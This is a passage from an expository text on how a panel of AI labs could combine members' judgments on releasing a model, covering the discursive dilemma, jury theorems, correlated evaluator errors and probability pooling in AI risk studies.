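Σⱼ xⱼ uᵢⱼ ≥ τᵢ.

In one of their examples, no single option satisfies all three stakeholders, but a mix does:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mix of 25%, 60% and 15% |
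|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

An algorithm proposes a mix, and each stakeholder answers yes or no without having to reveal their scores. When one says no, the algorithm varies the proportions to find where that stakeholder's answer changes, then proposes a mix that meets every standard it has learned so far. It ends with either a mix that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists. With n stakeholders, m options and scores measured in steps of ε, the worst-case number of questions grows like n² + nm log(1/ε).

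A proof that no acceptable mix exists would be useful to a deadlocked panel. If one lab wants at least 60 per cent of requests to go to the first of two options and another wants at least 60 per cent to go to the second, no split can satisfy both. Further negotiation over proportions is then pointless, and the developer has to offer something new, such as better safeguards.

The averaging is harder to accept for deliberate misuse. If the developer sends a random 10 per cent of requests to a less protected model, an attacker who repeats a request ten times has a 65 per cent chance of reaching that model at least once. Assigning each user permanently to one model would help, unless attackers can open many accounts. The method also gives no findings on p or q, so the developer learns which mix is acceptable but not why the others failed.

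### Choosing the closest consistent verdict

*Distance-based rules* always give a consistent set of verdicts and don't favour premises or conclusions in advance. Mongin connects them with work in computer science on merging databases that conflict. The simplest version works as follows:

1. List every complete and consistent set of verdicts.
2. For each set, count the questions on which each member disagrees with it.
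3. Add up these counts over all members.
4. Choose the set with the lowest total.

The labs can choose from four sets. The table gives the totals for the original panel and for two larger panels whose members each think like lab A, B or C.

| Possible verdicts | One of each type | 3 like A, 2 like B, 2 like C | 1 like A, 2 like B, 2 like C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, withhold | 4 | **8** | 8 |
| p, not q, release | 4 | 10 | **6** |
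| not p, q, release | 4 | 10 | **6** |
| not p, not q, release | 5 | 13 | 7 |

On the original panel, three sets tie, so the method doesn't settle the verdict. On the panel of seven, the method accepts the premises and the panel withholds the model. On the panel of five, the model is released, but the sets tie over which premise is false. The panel could announce only that at least one premise is false, since the tied sets agree on that.

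The majority verdicts contradict each other on all three panels, and the method resolves the conflict by overruling the narrowest majority. On the panel of seven, p and q each pass by five to two and r fails by only four to three, so the panel reverses its verdict on r. On the panel of five, r fails by four to one while the premises pass by three to two, so the panel must reverse its verdict on a premise instead. The method's main attraction is that the strength of the members' views determines whether the panel keeps its verdicts on the premises or on the conclusion.

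The method violates independence, because the verdict on r also depends on the votes on p and q. The result can also change with the list of questions. If the original panel counted disagreements about r twice, the total for withholding would be 6 and the lowest total for release would be 5, so the tie would break in favour of release. Adding a second question that means the same as r would have the same effect. Doubling the weight of both premises would instead lead the panel to withhold the model. Members would need to agree on the questions and weights in advance, and they could easily repeat the argument over whether premises or conclusions matter more.

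The calculation is trivial for two premises, but the number of consistent sets doubles with each independent premise, reaching 1,024 with ten premises and more than a billion with thirty. No known method is fast on every large agenda, although *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) looks for ways of expressing the questions that keep the calculation manageable. A release panel with a handful of premises could do the calculation in a spreadsheet and publish it so that anyone could check the result.

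### Leaving a premise to the member who knows most

So far, every member's vote has counted equally, although one lab may know far more about biology and another about attacks on safeguards. The panel could use this knowledge by dividing up the questions:

1. It assigns each premise to one member or subgroup.
2. It adopts that expert's verdict as its own.
3. It applies the connection rule.

In the original profile, the result depends on which lab decides which proposition. If lab A decides p and lab C decides q, the panel withholds the model. If lab B decides q instead, the panel releases it.

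Each lab could be assigned to judge its own model, since it has tested that model the longest. Lab B would then release its model because it trusts the safeguards, and lab C would release its own because it sees little danger. Only lab A would hold its model back. This would be close to having no panel, and it would give each decision to the member that gains most from the release.

Outside specialists would avoid that conflict of interest, but dividing the premises among them creates another problem. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) describes a committee on climate change. Half its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a critical level, and the other half on whether exceeding that level would cause global warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other's. If the committee follows its experts on both questions,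 it must conclude that there will be global warming, although every member denies it.

The same can happen on an AI panel where a biologist decides whether the model gives substantial help (p) and a security expert decides whether its safeguards can be bypassed (q). The biologist thinks the model gives substantial help but trusts the safeguards. The security expert can bypass the safeguards but doubts that the model helps much. The panel accepts p and q and withholds the model, though both specialists would release it.

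Dietrich and List proved that this conflict is hard to avoid. Call a member *decisive* on a proposition if the group accepts it exactly when that member does. No rule that always gives consistent verdicts can meet all three of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of complete and consistent individual views.
- At least two members are each decisive on at least one proposition and its negation.
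- The group accepts whatever every member accepts.

The result holds exactly when the agenda is *connected*. Roughly, this means that for any two propositions, accepting or rejecting one can limit the group's possible verdicts on the other, given its verdicts on the rest. The labs' agenda is connected. For example, once the panel has decided to release the model, it can't accept both p and q.

Replacing individual experts with subcommittees doesn't remove the impossibility, even if a subcommittee decides its question only when all its members agree. Delegating only one premise doesn't help either. Suppose lab B alone decides p, while the whole panel votes on q. Lab B accepts p and rejects q, and the other two labs reject p and accept q. The panel then finds both premises true and must withhold a model that all three labs would release.

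Dietrich and List describe several ways out:

- *A member defers.* If at least one member adopts the experts' views on their own questions, the conflict can't arise. On the AI panel, this member would accept p and q, and so would also vote to withhold.
- *A member stays agnostic.* It is also enough if one member holds no view that could conflict with the experts' verdicts. This member would have to leave r open too.
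- *The experts' questions are unrelated.* This would work for separate topics, but p and q both bear on r.
- *The experts' rights have limits.* The panel could follow an expert only if the verdict doesn't conflict with a unanimous view.

If the panel can't arrange any of these, it has to choose between its experts' findings and its members' unanimous opinion. For factual questions, Dietrich and List say the choice depends on which is more likely to be right. Here there is some reason to prefer the experts' findings. The biologist and the security expert each favour release only because of a view about the other's subject. If they read each other's findings before voting on r, at least one might well defer, and they would no longer be unanimous. This argument fails if the panel gives a premise to a lab simply because that lab built the model, rather than for what the lab knows.

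### The methods compared

The table assumes an odd number of members and a rule of the form "withhold if and only if every premise holds". Under these assumptions, all the methods avoid contradictory verdicts.

| Method | Original three labs | Questions left open | Can it withhold a model that every member would release? | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Withhold | None | Only with three or more premises | May overrule the majority on release | Regular rulings with published reasons |
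| Conclusion-based | Release | All premises | No | No shared reasons | Single decisions on confidential evidence |
| In sequence | Depends on the order | None | Only with three or more premises | The order can decide the result | Evidence that arrives in stages |
| Quota above (k − 1)/k | Undecided | Any that miss the quota | No | The default may decide | Larger panels that can wait |
| Unanimity | Undecided | Any that members dispute | No | Every member has a veto | Releases that nobody can reverse |
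| Distance-based | Three-way tie | None, once the panel breaks ties | No | Depends on the list and weights of questions | Larger panels with few questions |
| Delegation | Depends on who decides what | None | Yes, even with two premises | Members have unequal say | Technical premises and independent experts |

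## Which method is more often right

In the original profile, the labs withhold the model if they vote on the premises and release it if they vote on the conclusion. Only one of these decisions can be correct. We can compare the two procedures by treating p and q as matters of fact. Whatever the labs believe, the model either gives substantial help, as the panel has defined it, or it doesn't. If the connection rule is fixed, r also has a correct answer. The panel should withhold the model if both premises are true and release it otherwise.

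### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet studied majority votes on a single yes/no question in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his theorem in modern form. It has two assumptions:

- *Competence*: every member has the same probability a of being right, and a is greater than one half.
- *Independence*: whether one member is right has no bearing on whether the others are.

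For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. This probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If three labs are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven labs, the figure is 92 per cent.

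### Three labs, two premises

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz extend this reasoning to linked questions. Their example is a university department that grants a lecturer tenure only if both teaching and research are good enough. They also assume that a member's accuracy on one premise doesn't depend on the other premise or on whether the member judged it correctly.

Suppose both premises are true, so the labs should withhold the model. If they vote on the premises, they need a correct majority on each, which has probability 0.784 × 0.784 = 0.615. If they vote on the conclusion, a lab votes to withhold only if it accepts both premises, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. At least two labs do so with probability 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³ = 0.485.

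If only p is true, the labs should release the model. A vote on the premises gives the wrong verdict if the majority correctly accepts p and wrongly accepts q, which happens with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169. In a direct vote, each lab accepts both premises with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and at least two labs do so with probability 0.114. If neither premise is true, a vote on the premises gives the wrong verdict with probability 0.216² = 0.047. Each lab then accepts both premises with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so a direct vote gives the wrong verdict with probability 0.023.

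| Facts | Correct decision | Premise-based procedure right | Conclusion-based procedure right | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | Withhold | 61% | 49% | 13.0 |
| Only one true | Release | 83% | 89% | 5.6 |
| Neither true | Release | 95% | 98% | 2.4 |

The last column is also the probability of a discursive dilemma, because the procedures disagree only when the majority verdicts contradict each other. When they disagree, the premise-based procedure always withholds the model and the conclusion-based procedure always releases it. The premise-based procedure is therefore right more often about dangerous models, meaning those for which both premises are true, and less often about safe ones.

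Which procedure is right more often overall depends on how common dangerous models are. If each premise is true of half of all models, independently of the other, both procedures are right about 81 per cent of the time. The conclusion-based procedure does better if the premises are true less often than that, and the premise-based procedure does better if they are true much more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based procedure is more accurate in most cases. The conclusion-based procedure tends to do relatively better when the group is small, its members are less accurate and the two premises are rarely both true.

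### Right for the right reasons

A panel can reach the correct decision for the wrong reasons. Suppose the model gives substantial help but its safeguards hold. If the majority gets both premises wrong, it concludes that the model is harmless and its safeguards are weak, and it correctly releases the model. The developer might then spend months repairing safeguards that already work.

Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often each procedure is right *for the right reasons*. For the premise-based procedure, this means that the majority is right about each premise, and for the conclusion-based procedure, that a majority of members are each right about both premises. With three labs, the probability is 61 per cent for the premise-based procedure and 49 per cent for the conclusion-based one, whichever premises are true.

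By this standard, the premise-based procedure never does worse than the direct vote. If the same two labs are right about both premises, a majority is right about each. The reverse doesn't hold, because labs A and B might be right about p while labs A and C are right about q. When only one premise is true, luck therefore accounts for about 40 percentage points of the direct vote's higher score of 89 per cent, compared with 22 for the premise-based procedure.

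Whether luck matters depends on what the panel's verdict is for. A regulator that publishes reasons, or that will apply its findings to the next model, needs the findings to be correct. A regulator making a single decision may care only about the result. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that some philosophers count a true belief as knowledge if a reliable method produced it. On that view, the direct vote can sometimes give a group more knowledge, even though it gives the group no shared reasons.

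### When more members make the direct vote worse

If both premises are true, adding labs that are right about each premise 70 per cent of the time makes the conclusion-based procedure less accurate. Each lab has only a 49 per cent chance of recognising that both are true, so it is slightly more likely than not to vote the wrong way on the conclusion. Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse, because a larger panel brings the share of votes to withhold closer to 49 per cent, which is less than a majority.

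The direct vote improves as the panel grows only if a² is greater than one half, so a must be above √0.5, or about 0.707. The table shows how often a panel correctly withholds a model when both premises are true.

| Members | Premise-based, members 70% accurate | Conclusion-based, members 70% accurate | Conclusion-based, members 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| 11 | 85% | 47% | 66% |
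| 101 | Over 99.9% | 42% | 90% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 26% | Over 99.9% |

When at least one premise is false, both procedures approach certainty of a correct verdict as the group grows, and the direct vote does so faster. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) extends these results to any number of premises. When all k premises are true, a larger group helps the direct vote only if members' accuracy on each premise exceeds the kth root of one half, which is 79 per cent for three premises, 87 per cent for five and 93 per cent for ten. A direct vote on a long safety checklist could therefore fail to stop a dangerous model even if every member were quite good at judging each item.

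No AI panel will have 1,001 labs, and better judgement helps a small panel more than extra members would. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) calculates how large a group must be for the premise-based procedure to recognise two true premises at least 95 per cent of the time. It takes 95 members if each is right 60 per cent of the time, 23 at 70 per cent, 9 at 80 per cent and 5 at 90 per cent. Three labs would each need to be right just over 90 per cent of the time.

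A difficulty with the premise-based procedure is that its result can depend on how finely the panel divides the premises. Suppose q is true if attackers can bypass the safeguards either with clever prompts or by retraining the model. A majority might reject each route even though a different majority believes at least one works. The panel would then accept q if it voted on q itself and reject it if it voted on the routes. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out this instability but leave open how serious it is. The panel should at least choose the level of detail before it sees the votes.

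### How often the dilemma arises

How much the choice of procedure matters also depends on how likely a dilemma is. If each lab is equally likely to accept both premises, only p, only q or neither, three labs produce a dilemma in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. The six cases are the different ways to assign the original profile's three sets of views to the labs.

This probability rises to 25 per cent in larger groups, but List shows that small changes in members' views can have a large effect. The first column gives the probability, in per cent, that a member accepts both premises, only p, only q or neither.

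| Both / only p / only q / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 51 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 31% | 54% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 30% | 24% | Under 1% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22% | 62% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

As the group grows, a dilemma becomes almost certain if each member is more likely than not to accept p, and likewise q, but less likely than not to accept both. If any of these inequalities is reversed, the probability of a dilemma falls towards zero. In the second row, for example, a member has a 51 per cent chance of accepting each premise but only a 26 per cent chance of accepting both. In the third row, the chance of accepting q is 49 per cent, so the probability of a dilemma eventually falls towards zero.

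The dilemma becomes almost certain in a large group if both premises are true and members' accuracy is between 50 and 70.7 per cent. It disappears if members are more accurate than that or if either premise is false. Large groups of moderately accurate members are therefore most likely to contradict themselves about dangerous models.

List also gives some evidence from a real vote. In 1990, Californians accepted two of three related environmental proposals and rejected the third. Fewer than 6 per cent of sampled voters had chosen that combination. A separate statewide vote on the whole package would presumably have failed.

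These results assume that a member's judgements on the two premises are independent. Dilemmas become rarer if labs with good testers tend to be right about both premises and labs with poor testers wrong about both. List shows that if each lab is right about p exactly when it is right about q, the dilemma never occurs and the two procedures always agree.

### What each mistake costs

Releasing a dangerous model and withholding a safe one do unequal harm, so Alabert and Farré compare the procedures with different weights for the two errors. They measure wrongful withholding when exactly one premise is true, the case where it is most likely. If releasing a dangerous model counts at least as heavily as withholding a safe one, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd-sized group of three or more and every accuracy above one half.

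With three members who are right 70 per cent of the time, the direct vote is better only if wrongful withholding counts more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as the opposite error. With eleven members who are right 75 per cent of the time, wrongful withholding must count almost eleven times as heavily.

However, these weights apply to error *rates*, and safe models may be much more common than dangerous ones. If each premise is true of one model in five, independently of the other, then 40 models in 1,000 are dangerous. The table shows how three labs that are 70 per cent accurate would judge those 1,000 models on average.

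| Per 1,000 models | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released (out of 40) | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Safe models withheld (out of 960) | 84.1 | 51.0 |
| All mistakes | 99.5 | 71.6 |

The direct vote makes fewer mistakes than voting on the premises, but this alone is a poor reason to choose it, since a panel that released every model without reviewing it would make only 40 mistakes. Voting on the premises stops about five more dangerous models and holds back 33 more safe ones, so it is the better choice if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 6.4 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

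The original profile gives the same figure. Before the vote, the odds that p is true are 1 to 4. A two-to-one vote for p by labs that are 70 per cent accurate multiplies these odds by 7/3, which gives p a probability of about 37 per cent. The same goes for q, so the probability that both premises are true is about 0.37 × 0.37, or 14 per cent. The model is therefore probably safe, even though the majority accepted both premises. Withholding it is still right if the possible harm is more than 6.4 times the loss from delay.

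For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the harm could easily exceed that, especially if people can download the model. For a security tool that runs on the developer's own servers, the ratio might be low enough to favour the direct vote.

This advice reverses if either premise alone is enough to withhold a model. List shows that the results for "or" mirror those for "and". Suppose exactly one premise is true and three labs each judge each premise correctly 70 per cent of the time. They correctly withhold the model 89 per cent of the time when they vote on the conclusion and 83 per cent when they vote on the premises. A panel that most fears a dangerous release should therefore vote on the conclusion in this case.

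### Shared tests and shared mistakes

Dietrich and List generalise Condorcet's theorem to several linked questions, including numerical ones. Their Theorem 4 concerns the median, which for a yes/no question is the same as the majority verdict. It makes three assumptions:

- *Independence*: given the facts, members' judgements are independent.
- *Homogeneity*: given the facts, each member's judgements have the same probability distribution.
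- *Competence on every question*: whatever the facts, each member has a probability above one half of not underestimating the true value, and a probability above one half of not overestimating it.

Under these assumptions, the median's probability of being exactly right on each question rises toward 1 as the group grows. The risk that its answers contradict each other eventually disappears too, because the true answers are consistent.

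This is compatible with List's finding that contradictions can become almost certain, because Theorem 4 requires members to be competent on the conclusion as well as on the premises. When both premises are true, labs that are right about each 70 per cent of the time are right about the conclusion, r, only 49 per cent of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Dietrich and List themselves call the assumptions of Theorem 4 "very unrealistic". Unequal ability is the least serious problem, because the median of a very large group still approaches the truth if members are competent on average. Independence is harder to defend, because members may have talked to each other, read the same evidence or worked under the same conditions.

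A secret ballot would not make labs' judgements independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes if their judgements have a common cause. AI labs may, for example, use the same benchmarks, hire the same outside evaluators and overlook the same kind of attack. If a benchmark fails to reveal what a model can do, every lab that relies on it may underestimate the model.

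One can restore independence mathematically by holding fixed the common causes of labs' judgments, such as a particular benchmark result. But if that result is misleading, most labs will probably be wrong, and the competence assumption fails instead. Dietrich and List therefore replace it in Theorem 5 with a tendency to competence. Members may be right less than half the time in some situations, as long as each such accuracy is no more likely than one equally far above half. An accuracy of 40 per cent, for example, must be no more likely than one of 60 per cent. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy usually has a ceiling below 100 per cent, because extra members can't correct evidence that misleads them all.

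There seem to be no measurements of how strongly AI labs' errors are correlated, but there are some for AI models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

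effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main set of questions φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

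Labs have experts who can investigate a disagreement, but their errors would still be correlated, like those of language models, if the labs relied on the same evidence. Suppose that on each premise there is a 39 per cent chance that all three labs adopt the result of one shared test, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each lab judges independently with the same accuracy. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.39, like those of Kohli's judges. If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure is right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent if the labs always judged independently. The conclusion-based procedure is right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 49. The choice of procedure matters less because the labs disagree less often. Adding more labs of the same kind could never raise the majority's accuracy on a premise above 88 per cent.

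It is therefore hard to make a panel's verdicts both comparable and independent. A common test ensures that all labs answer the same question, but it can also lead them to the same wrong answer. The panel could keep the common wording and threshold but collect evidence in more than one way. For example, one evaluator could run the agreed test while another tries to break the safeguards using methods of its own choosing.

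Research on AI judges gives some support for choosing more varied evaluators over simply adding more of them. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product labels for online shops. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new set of instructions. For a release panel, an evaluator with its own methods would probably add more than a fourth lab that repeats the same benchmark.

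## Combining probabilities and numerical thresholds

A yes/no vote loses information. A lab that puts the chance of a successful attack at 19 per cent and a lab that puts it at 1 per cent both vote "below 20 per cent". The labs could instead state their probabilities, and the panel could compare a combined figure with a *risk threshold*, a level of expected or probable harm above which the risk counts as unacceptable. But the decision could still depend on whether the panel combined the separate estimates behind each lab's final figure or only the final figures.

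### Two steps of an attack

Suppose an attacker has to break into a company's network and then take over its servers. The three experts on a panel estimate how likely an attacker is to complete each step with an AI model's help. The second estimate assumes the first step has succeeded, so multiplying the two gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds. The panel will withhold the model if that probability is above 0.2.

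| | First step | Second step, if the first succeeds | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Expert 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.14** |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.09** |

If the panel combines the estimates step by step, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with either the mean or the median, and it withholds the model. If each expert multiplies first and the panel then combines the products, it gets a mean of 0.14 or a median of 0.09, and it releases the model. These are the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures applied to numbers instead of votes. The general impossibility result also covers numbers, so a different kind of average may avoid this conflict but will have some other drawback.

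For means, a simple formula gives the gap:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance.

The covariance is negative if experts who give a high figure for one step tend to give a low figure for the other. Here it is about −0.107, which lowers 0.25 to 0.143.

Averaging step by step also mishandles the condition on the second step. Expert 2's figure of 0.9 applies only to attackers who have broken in, and expert 2 thinks few attackers will break in. If the panel weights each expert's second figure by that expert's first, it gets (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.29. Multiplying this by 0.5 gives 0.14 again. A panel that averages the products can therefore publish figures for each step, but they should be 0.5 and 0.29.

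Combining at the end also has a weakness, because experts can agree on the final probability for opposite reasons, as experts 1 and 2 do on 0.09. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*. If expert 1 knows more about break-ins and expert 2 more about servers, the best estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the reverse is true, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Averaging the products gives neither estimate. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, objects to standard averaging rules because they preserve such agreements, and proposes combining how confident members are in their beliefs. Hill describes the result as the first rule for probabilities that can properly handle experts who know more about some issues than others.

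### Attempts, success and harm

Estimates of expected harm usually have at least three factors:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose labs A, B and C estimate each factor for a new model, and the panel's limit is $20 million a year.

| | Attempts a year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 200 | 10% | $5 million | $100 million |
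| Lab B | 100 | 5% | $2 million | $10 million |
| Lab C | 50 | 2% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mean | 117 | 5.7% | $2.7 million | **$37 million** |
| Median | 100 | 5% | $2 million | **$10 million** |

Multiplying the three means gives about $18 million, so the panel releases the model. Averaging the labs' final figures gives $37 million, so the panel withholds the model. In the attack example, combining step by step gave the higher figure because the experts' disagreements offset each other. Here it gives the lower figure because lab A is the most worried about every factor and its high estimates compound. A panel can't tell whether averaging before or after multiplying is more cautious until it knows how its members disagree.

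The medians give $10 million in both orders because lab B is in the middle on every factor. But the median reflects only the middle lab's estimate, so it would stay at $10 million even if lab A's figure were $1 billion. If the panel thinks each lab is equally likely to be right, the expected harm is the mean, $37 million.

The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, also gives about $10 million in both orders, because multiplying geometric means gives the geometric mean of the products. But the order matters again if the panel adds up the harm from several kinds of attack. The geometric means of the probabilities of success and failure also usually don't add up to 1. In the attack example, both are 0.36 for the first step.

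### Linear and geometric pooling

*Opinion pooling* means combining several members' probabilities into one group probability. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where Pᵢ(A) is member i's probability for event A and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, calls it the most popular proposal in economics, statistics and risk analysis. *Geometric pooling* multiplies instead. For each complete outcome ω,

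P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

where the constant c makes the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1.

| | Linear, fixed weights | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's probability for an event depends only on members' probabilities for that event | Yes | No |
| Pooling before or after shared new evidence gives the same result | No | Yes |
| If all members think two steps are independent, so does the panel | No | Yes |
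| One member's probability of zero forces the panel's to zero | No | Yes |

The first row matters when a panel lists the possible outcomes. With equal weights, linear pooling gives the attack a 0.14 probability of success however finely the panel divides the ways it could fail. Geometric pooling gives 0.13 if the panel lists only success and failure. If the panel lists failure at the first step and failure at the second step separately, geometric pooling gives 0.21, which is above the limit of 0.2, although no expert has changed an estimate.

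Geometric pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling. Suppose two labs put the probability that a model's safeguards can be bypassed at 0.9 and 0.1, and then see a test result that is four times as likely if the safeguards can be bypassed. Both rules give a pooled probability of 0.5 before the test, and the result raises it to 0.8. If the labs instead update first, they reach 0.97 and 0.31. Geometric pooling of these figures still gives 0.8, but linear pooling gives 0.64. With a limit of 0.7, the verdict under linear pooling would depend on whether the panel met before or after the test. The rule Hill proposes in the 2023 paper avoids this kind of dependence.

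Linear pooling can avoid the problem if the panel also adjusts its weights according to how well each lab predicted the result. Suppose the result had a probability of 0.8 if the safeguards could be bypassed and 0.2 if they couldn't. The first lab would then have given the result an overall probability of 0.74, and the second 0.26. Using these probabilities as weights, the average of the labs' updated figures is 0.8. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that weather forecasters use a similar method to combine models. For AI catastrophes, there are few outcomes to score predictions against.

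#### Losing an independence that everyone accepts

If a panel averages its members' probability distributions using the same set of weights for every event, the result is always coherent, but it can lose a judgment that all the members share. Suppose one expert gives each of two attack steps a probability of 0.9, another gives each step 0.1, and both think the steps are independent. Their probabilities for the whole attack are 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41 with equal weights. Each step has an average probability of 0.5, so the whole attack would have a probability of 0.25 if the steps were independent. In the pooled distribution, however, success at the first step raises the probability of success at the second from 0.5 to 0.82.

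That may be reasonable. If the first step succeeds, the expert who expected success looks more likely to be right, so the second step looks easier too. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume independent factors, though an AI model's capabilities are probably highly correlated across the steps of an attack. A model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it escape detection. If the experts really disagree about how capable the model is, 0.41 is the better figure.

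The argument fails if the steps depend on unrelated facts. Suppose the first step depends on the model's coding skill and the second on whether a power station has a working backup. Being right about the model doesn't make an expert more likely to be right about the power station. Linear pooling treats each expert's views as a package, so it links the two steps without any basis, and 0.25 is more sensible.

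### How AI risk studies combine their experts

Researchers who quantify AI risk have made this choice in different ways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies how far to trust an argument that a model is safe. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with language models.

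| Study | Panel | What it combines | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, cyberattacks | Nine cybersecurity experts | Each expert's distribution for total harm | At the end |
| Murray and colleagues, general method | Five simulated experts | Each separate estimate | At the steps |
| Barrett and colleagues | Fifty simulated experts | The probability of each basic claim | At the steps |
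| Lorenz and Fritz | Five simulated experts | Each separate quantity | At the steps |

#### Nine experts and one ransomware attack

The December papers use a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them alone. The researchers combine the revised estimates. For the cyber study, the researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine considered a ransomware attack on a small company. The risk model had ten factors, and the experts estimated each one for five levels of AI ability, so each person made 50 estimates per round. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

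The researchers then combined the answers as follows:

1. They fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers for each factor. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the fitted lower and upper bounds and m is the best guess.
2. The computer picked one expert at random, with equal chances for all nine.
3. It drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions alone.
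4. It multiplied the values to get a year's damage.
5. It repeated this many times and kept all the results.

This amounts to linear pooling at the end, with equal weights. For the three experts in the attack example, it would give an average probability of 0.14. Murray and colleagues use one expert at a time because a person's estimates for different factors are correlated. They also say that combining the experts' best guesses directly is statistically unsound. A best guess is usually the value a person thinks most likely, and an average of such values doesn't describe the group's overall distribution.

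The methodology paper gives another reason to keep each expert's answers together. Experts who estimate a narrow step may have different mechanisms in mind, and Murray and colleagues warn that the experts' combined figures may then describe no coherent attack. In the earlier example, Expert 1 may be thinking of a deceptive email, which gets attackers in easily but leaves them with few privileges, while Expert 2 may be thinking of a direct assault on a well-defended server. If so, averaging their estimates for each step would produce figures that fit neither attack.

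The human panel's results were so skewed that the mean total risk was higher than the 75th percentile. A threshold set between the two would have been exceeded by the mean but not by at least three-quarters of the simulated results. The experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. The researchers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. Weighting the experts equally gives a confident outlier as much influence as anyone else, which helps if the outlier has seen something the others missed and does harm otherwise. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

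They also put the ransomware questions to simulated experts, copies of a language model given different professional profiles. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If one panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each half as high as another's, its estimate of expected harm is an eighth as high. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

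#### Confidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Barrett and colleagues examine one whose main claim is that releasing a model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk. This claim depends on others, for example that the company would take the model offline within a day if the safety claim became false.

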